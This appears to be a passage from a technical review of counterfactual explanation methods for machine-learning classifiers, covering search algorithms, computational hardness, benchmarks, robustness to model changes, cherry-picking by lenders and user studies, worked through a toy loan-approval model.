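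Exact solvers handle categories easily, because "exactly one of these categories applies" is an ordinary logical rule. For ordered categories such as education, another rule can specify that anyone with a master's degree also has the lower qualifications.

The main drawbacks of exact methods are that they need the complete model in a form the solver can process and that they can be slow. Khouna and colleagues still think they are worth using, because in experiments heuristics recommended changes more than ten times larger than necessary. They add that these errors may affect people unequally: one applicant may get nearly minimal advice while another is told to do far more than she needs to, and neither could tell from the advice alone. This is a strong argument for exact methods, provided that the distance being minimized reflects real effort.

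### Growing spheres and breeding candidates

Growing Spheres, by Laugel and co-authors, needs nothing but the model's decisions. In Guidotti's description, it works roughly like this:

1. Scatter random points in a sphere around the applicant and ask the model about each.
2. If the model approves any of them, halve the radius and try again, until it refuses them all.
3. Search outwards from there, layer by layer, until an approved point appears.
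4. Return the approved point closest to the applicant.

In the original loan model, the nearest approved applicant is 4.4 away in a straight line. A sphere of radius 5 reaches just past the boundary, and about one random point in 86 inside it lands on the approved side, so a few hundred queries would normally be enough. If the model had 50 features and the boundary were equally far away, the share would be less than one in 10¹⁵. The sphere would have to grow much larger before a random point crossed the boundary, so the method would return an applicant much further away than necessary. The method also has no natural way to sample categorical features, and Verma and colleagues report that it filters them out.

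Genetic algorithms handle categories better because they can swap one value for another. GeCo, by Schleich and co-authors, keeps a population of altered versions of the applicant. It changes some at random, combines the features of others and keeps the best. Suppose one candidate earns 6 more than the original applicant and scores 31, while another owes 2 less and scores 29. The bank would refuse both, but combining the two changes gives a candidate that scores exactly 35, which the bank would approve.

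GeCo lets users write rules about which changes are plausible and feasible, and applies them whenever it creates candidates. It saves time by grouping candidates that share values and evaluating parts of the classifier only once. None of this shows how close the result is to the best one. A second run may also give the same person different advice, which is awkward for a bank that has to justify its earlier advice.

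### Copying values from a real case

NICE, by Brughmans and Martens, first finds the person most similar to the applicant among those in the training data whom the model correctly approves. It measures similarity by combining scaled differences for numbers with match or mismatch for categories. The basic version returns that person as the counterfactual. The other versions start from the applicant and copy in that person's values one at a time, choosing each value with a reward for sparsity, plausibility or another property.

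Suppose the nearest approved customer is again the man with an income of 60, a debt of 20 and an age of 40. Copying his income alone gets the applicant approved, so the method can stop after one change. She learns that an income of 60 would have been enough. An income of 50 would also have been enough, but the method can't find it because it only copies values from the approved case.

If every feature may change and the bank has correctly approved somebody, NICE can always fall back on copying all of that person's values, which gives the applicant the same features as that person. Fixed features remove this guarantee. If the approved person differs from the applicant only in being 50 years old, and the bank holds age fixed, there is nothing left to copy. Similarly, Guidotti notes that the simpler nearest-neighbour method has to check the decision again after restoring features that can't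 change.

He classes NICE as endogenous, meaning that it uses only values found in the data, and writes that endogenous methods naturally guarantee plausibility. This is true when the method returns one person's complete record from the data. It is less convincing when the method combines values from different people, which might give a 22-year-old the income of someone near retirement.

NICE needs only decisions from the model, but it also needs the data. The survey's table lists data access separately for some methods, which makes sense because a bank might let an auditor query its model without handing over customers' records.

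### Reading the changes off a small tree

LORE also needs only decisions, and it generates its own cases. Its genetic algorithm creates artificial neighbours of the applicant, some of whom the model approves and some of whom it refuses. LORE then trains a decision tree to separate them. For the original loan model, the tree might be:

- If debt is at most 10.4, approve.
- Otherwise, if income is above 49, approve.
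- Otherwise, refuse.

According to the applicant's own path, she was refused because her debt is above 10.4 and her income is 49 or below. The other paths give counterfactual rules. LORE selects the rules that reverse the fewest conditions, and here each of the two approving paths reverses only one.

However, a debt of 10.4 gives her a score of only 34.2, so the bank would refuse her again. The bank's real boundary slopes because income can make up for debt, but this kind of tree splits on one feature at a time, so it can only approximate the slope with steps. Any counterfactual from the tree therefore needs to be checked against the real model.

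Trees split on categories as easily as on numbers, and a short rule is easier to read than a list of altered values. Verma and colleagues list combining counterfactuals with reasons for the original decision as an open problem, and they regard LORE as an attempt to do this. They also complain that the LORE paper doesn't show the counterfactuals the method generates.

The five methods in Guidotti's tree group differ in the access they need to the model. Three, including LORE, train a tree to imitate the model. The other two, Feature Tweaking and RF-OCSE, explain a model that already consists of trees and need its internals. Feature Tweaking looks for small changes that move the applicant onto a path ending in approval in one tree, then checks the result for the whole forest. In the three-tree example, cutting her debt to 11 changes the second tree's vote to approval, but the other two still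 vote to reject her.

### Learning to produce counterfactuals in advance

All of these methods start a new search for each applicant. For the original loan model, that isn't necessary. The formula

x′ = x + (35 − score) / 5.25 × (1, −2, 0.5)

gives the nearest approved applicant, by straight-line distance, for anyone the bank refuses. A generative method tries to learn something like this formula for a model too complicated to write down.

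In 2019 Mahajan and co-authors used a variational autoencoder, which represents each case as a range of possibilities instead of a single point and can therefore produce several outputs. They trained it on many cases at once, with a loss that favours the desired decision and closeness to the original. They then fine-tuned it with examples of counterfactuals that satisfy known causal relations and examples that violate them. The trained network produces counterfactuals for a new applicant in a single pass. Verma and colleagues call this amortised inference, and Mahajan's method is the only one of their 29 algorithms that has it.

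Training requires the model's gradients, but producing counterfactuals afterwards doesn't. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* says that such methods are faster but have lower coverage, and that they work poorly on data that mixes numbers and categories. A network that has learned the formula slightly wrong might give an applicant a score of 34, and unlike a search, it doesn't keep going until the decision changes. The bank would also have to retrain it whenever the lending model changed.

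Guidotti classifies this method as optimisation, alongside REVISE. REVISE also uses a variational autoencoder but, unlike this method, runs a new search of its compressed space for every person. That difference would matter a great deal to someone who has to explain millions of decisions.

### Diffusion models, language models and whole groups

The 2022 tables have no row for diffusion models, which learn to produce realistic images by removing noise in many small steps. A counterfactual method can add some noise to the original image, then remove it while using the classifier's gradients to guide each step towards the desired class. The diffusion model keeps the result realistic, which guards against the imperceptible pixel changes used in adversarial attacks. The search takes many steps per image and, in this form, needs the classifier's gradients.

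Guidotti's table includes at least two methods built on language models. PCIG, from 2020, replaces the words that matter most to the decision with words of opposite meaning, and uses a language model to keep the sentence grammatical. Polyjuice, from 2021, is a version of GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned to rewrite sentences. The user marks which part to change and gives a code for the type of change, such as negation or deletion. Rewriting with a language model avoids the ungrammatical sentences that older text methods may produce when they delete words. But Polyjuice is a general-purpose generator, so the user still has to run its sentences through the classifier to see which ones change the decision.

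The language models that Arefeen and colleagues tested had the same gap. A language model that could query the classifier and revise its answers would in effect do heuristic search with better guesses. It would probably find valid answers much more often, but still couldn't guarantee that they were the nearest.

Another newer family explains decisions about groups. A lender might want to know what would have to change about a whole set of refused applicants for their scores to look like those of approved ones. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVER*, search for such a group without using the model's gradients. Their objective combines two distances, one between the original and altered applicants and one between the altered applicants' scores and the target scores. Each round goes as follows:

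1. Calculate how much each person contributes to the total.
2. Select the few people who contribute most.
3. Propose several sets of changes to those people only.
4. Keep the set with the lowest total, or leave everyone as they are if no proposal is better.

If three applicants score 25, 30 and 33 and the target for all of them is 35, their squared gaps are 100, 25 and 4. If the method can edit only one person per round, it would first edit the applicant who scores 25. At the end, a statistical test checks whether the group is close enough on both distances. If it isn't, the method returns nothing. Gu and colleagues' method needs only scores, so it can explain tree ensembles, which the earlier gradient-based version can't. It handles categories by giving each one a position in a numerical space where directions have a meaning. The result helps someone who sets lending policy, but it isn't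 designed to give each applicant her own easiest option.

### How hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual

Most methods return an answer that may not be the best. Complexity theory helps explain why. A problem is considered tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can verify a "yes" in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

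Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected the known results on whether a person has a counterfactual within a given cost:

| Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One linear classifier | Polynomial |
| One decision tree | Polynomial |
| Neural network with ReLU units, a common type | NP-complete |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, yes-or-no features | NP-complete |
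| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of decision trees that adds up their outputs | NP-hard |

Combining several models is enough to make the counterfactual search problem hard, even if it is easy for each model alone. Adding a plausibility requirement is also enough, since the problem becomes NP-complete even for one linear classifier if a neural network determines which applicants are realistic. For a nearest-neighbour classifier with continuous features, the difficulty depends on the distance measure, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time with straight-line distance but is NP-complete with Manhattan distance.

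These classifications are proved, but concluding that no polynomial algorithm exists for the hard cases requires assuming P ≠ NP. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) relies on the same assumption for a result about neural networks and tree ensembles. The result concerns sets of features whose alteration changes the decision with at least a chosen probability, measured on a dataset. No polynomial algorithm can always find such a set from which no feature can be dropped, which is a weaker requirement than finding the smallest set.

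Artelt and colleagues also proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of the 2017 objective within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, all with binary features.

This result is less about distance than it seems, because the objective also includes how far the model's output is from the desired one. A bank that has approved anyone already has a valid counterfactual for a rejected applicant. If the features are yes-or-no and distance is the number of features changed, that counterfactual is at most n times as far away as the nearest one, where n is the number of features. The exponential factor must therefore come from models for which it is hard to find any input with the desired output, which isn't the case for a bank with approved customers.

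Other researchers have asked whether the problem gets easier when some part of it is small. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) studied decision trees, rule sets, rule lists and ensembles of them. They showed that for rule sets and lists, the problem stays hard even when the explanation is short. A program can try every set of k features, but the number of sets grows roughly as the number of features to the power k. Their result makes it unlikely that any algorithm avoids this kind of growth. The result assumes that some problems in a class called W[2] have no such algorithm. Short explanations can still be manageable in practice, since 50 features have only 19,600 sets of three.

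*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives a similar result for the number of trees in an ensemble. With a fixed number of trees, finding the smallest change takes polynomial time, but the polynomial's exponent probably has to grow with that number. The need for a growing exponent depends on the corresponding assumption about W[1], a class contained in W[2].

None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) used it to argue that certain fast algorithms for learning the smallest tree ensemble can't exist. That argument no longer holds, because OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). P ≠ NP and the assumptions about W[1] and W[2]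 remain open, but the refutation removes one reason to believe them, since the hypothesis would have implied all three. NP-hardness by itself doesn't show that exact search must take exponential time.

Most of the hardness results concern yes-or-no features and the worst possible model. Artelt and colleagues call continuous features largely unexplored and found no complexity results for causal counterfactuals. They suggest accepting a counterfactual with reasonable properties in many applications instead of searching for the best one, whereas Khouna and colleagues want the best one because applicants would otherwise have to do more than necessary.

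Stopping an exact solver early saves time and still limits how far its answer can be from the best one. In the three-tree example, MACE's first four queries establish that an approved applicant exists within a distance of 7.5 and that none exists within 5. The bank could stop there and give her the answer already found, which requires at most one and a half times the smallest possible change.

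## What benchmarks, robustness tests and user studies show

An exact solver can prove that its answer is close to the nearest counterfactual, but closeness is only one requirement. Researchers compare methods on several requirements at once by running them on the same data and scoring the results.

### Fourteen methods on eighteen datasets

Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. Thirteen of the datasets involve classification, and in the other five the model predicts a number. Earlier studies had used different data splits, models and definitions of the scores, so a method could come out ahead because of the set-up. Furman and colleagues therefore used one procedure throughout. For classification it goes like this:

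1. Divide the dataset into five parts. Each part serves once as the test set, and the other four serve for training.
2. Train the classifiers to be explained, a logistic regression and a small neural network.
3. Train another network, called a normalizing flow, to estimate how common any given case is within each of the classifier's classes.
4. Run the method on test cases that the classifier puts outside the target class.
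5. Score the counterfactuals on validity, distance, share of features changed and log-density. The log-density comes from the flow, and a higher value means a more typical case.

The main results for individual cases cover seven methods on seven datasets. Most of the methods changed the decision every time, so the other scores do more to separate them:

| Method | Did well on | Did badly on |
|---|---|---|
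| CADEX | Distance (closest) | Validity on mixed data; density |
| DiCE | Number of changes (fewest) | Density |
| PPCEF | Validity, density, distance (second) | – |
| C-CHVAE | Validity, density, speed (12 seconds on average) | – |
| CEGP | Number of changes (second) | Speed (474 seconds on average) |
| SACE | Realism | Distance (much the furthest) |
| Artelt and Hammer's method | – | Validity (most erratic) |

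CEGP is Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. SACE builds counterfactuals from real cases, and PPCEF uses a normalizing flow to look for them where data is dense. According to the paper's results, PPCEF and C-CHVAE are strong on density, but according to its conclusion, SACE fits the data best. Perhaps the conclusion is based on another measure, such as the local outlier factor.

Furman and colleagues conclude that "no single method uniformly dominates". PPCEF comes closest, and its only gap is that it isn't among the three methods that make the fewest changes. Its density score needs some caution, because PPCEF searches for counterfactuals with high likelihood under a flow, and the benchmark also uses a flow to measure likelihood. Two people who worked on the benchmark also helped to invent PPCEF. The advantage probably isn't just an artefact, because C-CHVAE uses a different kind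 of network and scored well too.

They also tested methods that explain many decisions at once. AReS looks for one fixed change that works for everybody, and on census data it worked for only 17% of people. GLOBE-CE fixes the direction of the change but lets its size vary, and its changes were almost always valid. Varying the size helps because people need different amounts of change. In the loan model, the refused applicant scores 25 and needs 10 more income, while someone who scores 33 needs only 2 more. Telling both to earn 5 more would work only for the second, while telling each to earn as much more as they need would work for both.

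For models that predict a number, the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues did better than a newer one, CEARM. Both came about equally close to the target, but the older method took 7 seconds instead of 70 and found more realistic counterfactuals. This is limited evidence in its favor, because it was compared with only one other method.

The main results cover only classifiers with gradients, so a bank that uses decision trees can't tell from those results which method would suit it. The four main scores also leave out diversity, causality and whether the person can carry out the changes.

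### What the older benchmarks found

According to Furman and colleagues, CARLA, a library that Pawelczyk and co-authors released in 2021, was among the first to offer many methods and scores through one interface. It became one of the most widely used, but it let researchers choose their own models, preprocessing and constraints, so two papers that both used it could still have results that weren't comparable.

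Guidotti ran his own benchmark for his 2022 review. He used four datasets about people, with a random forest and a neural network for each, and explained 100 decisions per combination. He also varied how many counterfactuals he asked for. Among the methods with existing libraries, together with a case-based method that he implemented himself, he found:

- Only DiCE, a brute-force search and the case-based method returned at least 80% of the counterfactuals requested. Several others often returned none.
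- The 2017 method and CEGP found the closest counterfactuals, and DiCE and the case-based method found the most varied.
- Methods that return a single counterfactual gave more realistic ones than methods that return several.
- Only brute force and the case-based method returned many counterfactuals that people could act on. DiCE lets users say which features are fixed, but the version he tested didn't check that its answers complied.

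The first of these results is very different from the newer benchmark, where most methods nearly always succeeded. Settings may explain part of the gap, because Guidotti kept each library's defaults and ran some methods designed for neural networks on random forests. The failures also affect his other scores. Average distance covers only the people for whom a method found a counterfactual, and these were probably the easy cases, so the average distances for the 2017 method and CEGP may be too low.

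Guidotti advised readers to start with endogenous methods, which use only values found in the data, because they offered the best compromise. His case-based example comes from a 2020 paper by Keane and Smyth, which Furman and colleagues cite as the source of SACE. In Furman and colleagues' tests, SACE gave realistic counterfactuals, but they were much further from the original input than those of any other method. Guidotti's advice still makes sense for someone who cares most about realism, but it is hard to defend for someone who wants small changes.

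Guidotti wrote that no method at the time accounted for all the desirable properties and also worked with any model and any type of data. He is sometimes cited for the stronger claim that no method can have every desirable property. The newer benchmark is consistent with what he wrote but doesn't really test it, because a method could be good enough on every property without coming first on any of them. PPCEF is nearly that good on the four properties that Furman and colleagues scored. Guidotti thought causality was the most neglected property and knew of no published way to measure it. So his conclusion stands, mainly because nobody has run the test that could overturn it. The impossibility theorems of Amgoud and Cooper don't settle the question either, since their axioms cover different properties.

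### Seven answers for one applicant

Averages hide how different the answers can be for one person. Guidotti shows this with a 24-year-old man from the German credit data who wanted to borrow 3,271 marks over 20 months. A neural network refused him. Three methods found no counterfactual at all, and these are the first answers from the other seven:

| Method | What would have got him the loan |
|---|---|
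| Brute force | No telephone |
| CEML | No telephone |
| Growing Spheres | A co-applicant |
| Nearest neighbour | 33 months to repay |
| DiCE | 24 months to repay, a loan of 4,964 marks, higher instalments relative to income, longer at his address, age 35.5 |
| Case-based | No telephone, lower savings, real estate, lower instalments relative to income, less time at his address |
| Decision tree | No telephone, more credits at this bank, no known property, an instalment plan with a store, a managerial job |

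The seven methods form 21 pairs, 13 of which have no feature in common. DiCE and the case-based method share two features but move both in opposite directions. But four of the seven answers involve the telephone. Brute force shows that giving up the telephone is enough by itself, so the other four changes in the case-based and decision-tree answers are unnecessary. It is strange that having a telephone counts against the applicant, and this may be the most useful finding for the bank. For the applicant, only the answer involving a co-applicant is much use.

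Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, studied such differences on a larger scale. They ran ten counterfactual methods and two other explanation methods on 40 datasets with two models, producing more than 192,000 explanations. They call the disagreement "alarmingly high" and trace it mainly to the dataset and the type of algorithm. Someone with access to several methods could get a chosen feature into the explanation or keep it out. Similarly, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten algorithms gave widely varying answers for one applicant in Australian credit data.

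Variety isn't always bad, and there is a case for offering diverse counterfactuals. Brughmans and colleagues borrow a distinction between situations where everyone wants the same thing and those where interests conflict. A doctor and a patient who share a goal can look through several explanations together, but a bank that has refused a loan has a motive for what Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

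### Cherry-picking and how to choose

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define this kind of abuse in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. An organisation first specifies its models, its explanation methods and a rule for ranking the results. It has cherry-picked if it gives out an explanation other than the top-ranked one.

The definition is clear, but an outsider sees only the rule that the organisation chooses to disclose. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the lender ranks five counterfactuals by the number of features they change, the best is to earn €3,000 more and be a man. If it ranks them by straight-line distance after rescaling, the best is to earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the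 first. Both rules are standard, so the lender can look at the results, pick the second rule and never mention gender.

Hinns and colleagues considered auditors with three levels of access, from seeing only the explanations to seeing the full procedure. Even auditors with full access would struggle to detect cherry-picking, because its effect on closeness, sparsity and plausibility was often smaller than the ordinary variation between legitimate explanations. Rerunning the stated procedure and getting the same explanation also doesn't show that the lender chose the procedure honestly. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures fixed in advance, which seems right, since a lender then can't choose the procedure to suit the result.

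Somebody still has to decide on the rule. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, argues that there are no clear guidelines for scoring counterfactuals beyond checking validity. The complaint that Keane and colleagues made about plausibility, that researchers measure what their method was built to achieve, applies in his view to the other scores too. He recommends an approach that he and two co-authors published in 2024, which runs several methods and then narrows down the results. The loan model can illustrate it, with invented outlier factors:

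| Change | Features changed | MAD-weighted distance | Outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +10 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| Income +6, debt −2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| Income +6.4, debt −1.4, age +1.4 | 3 | 1.07 | 1.0 |
| Age +20 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.7 |

The first step is to discard any option that another option matches or beats on every score. This rules out waiting twenty years, because the raise of 10 changes as few features and is better on the other two scores. The remaining three options form a Pareto front, where choosing an option that is better on one score means choosing one that is worse on another.

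If the front is small, the applicant can look at all of it. Otherwise the program picks the option nearest to an imaginary ideal that has the best value in every column. One way to measure this is to rescale each column so that the best value on the front is 0 and the worst is 1, then take the straight-line distance from the ideal. The distances are then 1.00, 0.88 and 1.41, so the program recommends earning 6 more and owing 2 less.

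Stefanowski reports that the selected counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single methods. He considers it an advantage that users don't have to state their preferences. But the rescaling itself imposes a preference, because it treats the difference between one change and three as equal to the difference between outlier factors of 1.0 and 1.6. A bank could still cherry-pick by choosing the scores after seeing the options.

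### When a promise stops being true

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that an income of 50 would have got her the loan. She finds a job that pays 50 and applies again a year later, with her debt still 15. The bank has since retrained its model on new data, and the weight on debt has gone from −2 to −2.1. If we keep her age the same, her score is 50 − 31.5 + 15 = 33.5, and the bank refuses her again.

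Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, surveyed 35 methods that try to prevent such failures. They sort them by what changes:

| What changes | Methods | Question for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 18 | Will the advice work after retraining? |
| The choice among equally good models | 3 | Would the advice work if the bank had used another model? |
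| How exactly she follows the advice | 9 | Will a raise of 9.8 do instead of 10? |
| The input | 5 | Does someone almost identical get similar advice? |

The usual measure of robustness to model changes is validity after retraining, the share of counterfactuals that still work on the new model. In the example, suppose the new weight on debt is equally likely to be anywhere between −1.9 and −2.1. A raise of 10 then fails half the time, a raise of 10.75 fails a quarter of the time, and a raise of 11.5 never fails.

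A stricter approach looks for advice that still works after any change to the model up to a certain size. If each of the three weights can change by up to 5%, the worst case for the applicant is 0.95 for income, −2.1 for debt and 0.475 for age. Even this small uncertainty means that she needs a raise of 15 instead of 10, to an income of 55, or has to pay off 6.8 of her debt instead of 5.

Jiang and colleagues explain how to measure failures but don't collect failure rates. Rates from different papers would be hard to combine because some researchers retrain on shifted data, some retrain on another part of the same data, and some change only the network's random starting point. The survey reports that realistic counterfactuals are more likely than the nearest ones to stay valid under other models, both in theory and in tests, although the share that stayed valid was well below 100%.

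Many of the methods aim for a higher score than the applicant needs. This is enough for some kinds of robustness in linear models, but it may not be in neural networks, where a high-scoring point can sit on a narrow peak that disappears after retraining. Some methods therefore also require the points around the counterfactual to have high scores. Eighteen of the 35 methods come with a guarantee, though several of these guarantees are only probabilistic or limited to linear models.

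Jiang and colleagues cite experiments in which several robust methods found counterfactuals that required smaller changes than those found by methods that ignored robustness, although researchers often say that robust advice must require larger changes. Presumably the methods that ignored robustness had found counterfactuals far from the nearest one.

The second kind of robustness matters when several models are about equally accurate. Suppose the bank could also have used a model that approves anyone for whom 1.5 × income − debt is at least 55. Both models refuse the applicant, and both would approve her if her income were 50. But if she instead reduced her debt to 10, she would score only 50 on the second model, and only the first would approve her. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation*, from 2025, proposes definitions that state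 which models, or groups of models, a counterfactual has to hold for.

People also don't follow advice exactly. Suppose the applicant aims for a certain income and debt, but the results vary around her targets with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, her score has a standard deviation of √(1² + (2 × 0.5)²) = 1.4, and she fails half the time if she aims for exactly 35. She needs a raise of 11.2 to reduce the risk to 20%, and 12.3 to reduce it to 5%. One surveyed method lets people choose this risk, since some would accept a chance of failure to avoid the extra effort.

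The fourth kind concerns fairness between applicants. Two applicants refused by the three-tree bank from the section on search algorithms both have a debt of 15, but one has an income of 45.9 and the other 46.1. By Manhattan distance, the first applicant's nearest counterfactual is to pay off 4 of debt, while the second's is to pay off 2 and earn 1.9 more. Both answers are valid, but applicants this similar would find it odd to get different advice. Leofante and Potyka showed that methods that return one counterfactual can't always avoid such differences, and suggested returning a varied set. Here, both applicants could get both options.

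More worryingly, Slack and co-authors showed that a developer can train a neural network so that people in a protected group need to make larger changes than people in another group to get a favourable decision. The training exploits how sensitive the counterfactual search is to small changes in the input.

Some newer work uses these failures to detect changes in a model. Stefanowski and a co-author track how the recommended changes for groups of similar people shift over time, and treat a large shift as a sign that the model's boundary has moved. They compare directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the loan model, the straight-line change points along (1, −2, 0.5). The similarity between old and new directions is still above 0.999 after the small retraining described above, but it would be 0.49 if the new model gave debt no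 weight. The applicant's advice fails even after the small retraining, so this measure detects changes in how the model weighs features but can miss small shifts that invalidate the advice given to individuals.

### How often anyone asks users

Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations in 2021 and found that 36 contained a user study. The published version gives the number that tested a specific method both as 21% and as 25 of the 100 papers that propose methods. The two figures agree if the percentage is a share of all 117 papers, because 25/117 is 21%. In that case, the abstract's claim that 21% of the methods had been tested on users is slightly off, since the share of methods is 25%.

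The other counts were lower still, or not much better:

| Out of 100 method papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Tested the method on users | 25 |
| Compared it with a rival in a user study | 7 |
| Reported coverage, in some sense of the word | 22 |
| Made any comparative test | 40 |

The last number comes from a lenient count, which includes papers that compared a method only with variants of itself. A year earlier, Verma and colleagues found no user studies in their smaller set. Jiang and colleagues likewise report that none of the robustness studies in their survey tested with users whether fragile explanations bother people.

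The counts have also changed when repeated. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) write in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* that only about 7% of methods had been directly tested on users, but that figure is for methods compared with a rival.

### Whether explanations help people predict the model

Warren and colleagues ran a controlled study with 207 people. Participants saw 40 descriptions of individuals from census data and guessed whether a model would predict an income above $50,000. After each guess they saw the right answer and a counterfactual explanation. They then made 40 more guesses with no feedback, which measured what they had learned.

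One group got a separate counterfactual for each individual, so Tom would have needed to work 50 hours a week, Mary 62 and Joe 45. In the counterfactuals given to two other groups, similar individuals shared a target, and all three would have needed 50 hours. One of these two groups also got a hint that the individuals were related. Shared targets led to "modest but definite improvements" in people's understanding of the system.

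A shared target usually makes the individual counterfactuals worse by the reviews' standards. Joe would have needed only 45 hours, for example, so the shared target of 50 is further away than necessary. But people may learn more from a consistent pattern than from a series of minimal changes. The idea of a shared target came from farmers who were trying out a model that predicts disease in cows and wanted to see what several sick animals had in common. It would be less useful to an applicant who only wants her own loan.

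### What predicts satisfaction

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people like an explanation. In their data, 206 participants each rated 30 counterfactuals, taking 42 minutes on average. One described a divorced 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 20 hours a week and would have an above-average income if she had a bachelor's degree. Many of the scenarios came from real methods, and the researchers altered some to cover a wide range of quality.

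Participants rated their overall satisfaction and seven separate qualities. Domnich and colleagues dropped ten people who had failed several checks and fitted a linear formula that predicts satisfaction from the other ratings. The weights show how much satisfaction rises when one rating goes up by a point and the rest stay the same:

| Quality | Weight | Weight without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
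| Trust (the changes would bring the outcome) | 0.36 | – |
| Feasibility (the changes are realistic to make) | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The full formula accounts for about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction, and the one without feasibility and trust accounts for 58%. An explanation rated 5 out of 6 on everything, with ideal complexity, has a predicted satisfaction of 4.7. The prediction falls to 3.6 if feasibility drops to 2, but only to 4.2 if completeness drops to 2 instead.

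Of the reviews' requirements, actionability gets the clearest support, since it is almost the same as feasibility. Trust is related to validity, but it is a belief about the world, since participants never saw a model and had to judge whether a degree would really raise the woman's income. A counterfactual can be valid for a bank's model even if people doubt that the change would work in reality, which suggests that people care about causal relations even if they don't use the term.

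User ratings give less support to sparsity. People were more satisfied with explanations that seemed complete, which fits the finding of Förster and colleagues that people preferred two or three changes to one. Domnich and colleagues go further and suggest that added complexity needn't reduce satisfaction, but their formula can't show this because it fits a straight line to a scale whose ideal is in the middle. The complexity scale runs from −2 for "too simple" to 2 for "too complex", and their own charts show low satisfaction at both ends. A straight line fitted to that pattern is nearly flat even if complexity matters a lot.

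These weights have a more general problem. The same person gave all eight ratings for each scenario, and someone who dislikes an explanation will probably mark it down on everything. The ratings did move together, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 40% of their variation. This may be why fairness seems unimportant in the full formula. Every scenario that people considered unfair also had low satisfaction, but the other ratings already accounted for the effect.

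In the same study, people with medical or machine-learning backgrounds rated explanations differently, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.030. These were two of six background variables tested, and the usual correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. The differences may be real, but this is weak evidence for designing separate explanations for doctors.

None of the seven ratings measures closeness, which nearly every method tries to achieve. Participants also judged one counterfactual at a time, so the study can't show whether they would have liked to choose from several.

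Satisfaction and understanding also don't always go together. Domnich and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals helped people predict a model's decisions but didn't reliably increase their trust in it. They also cite one by van der Waa and co-authors that found more trust and satisfaction but no significant gain in prediction. Presentation can affect the ratings too. When Stefanowski's group prepared a survey on explanations of animal pictures, a pilot study showed that the methods' different graphics confused people, so a student had to redraw them all in one style to make the comparison fair.
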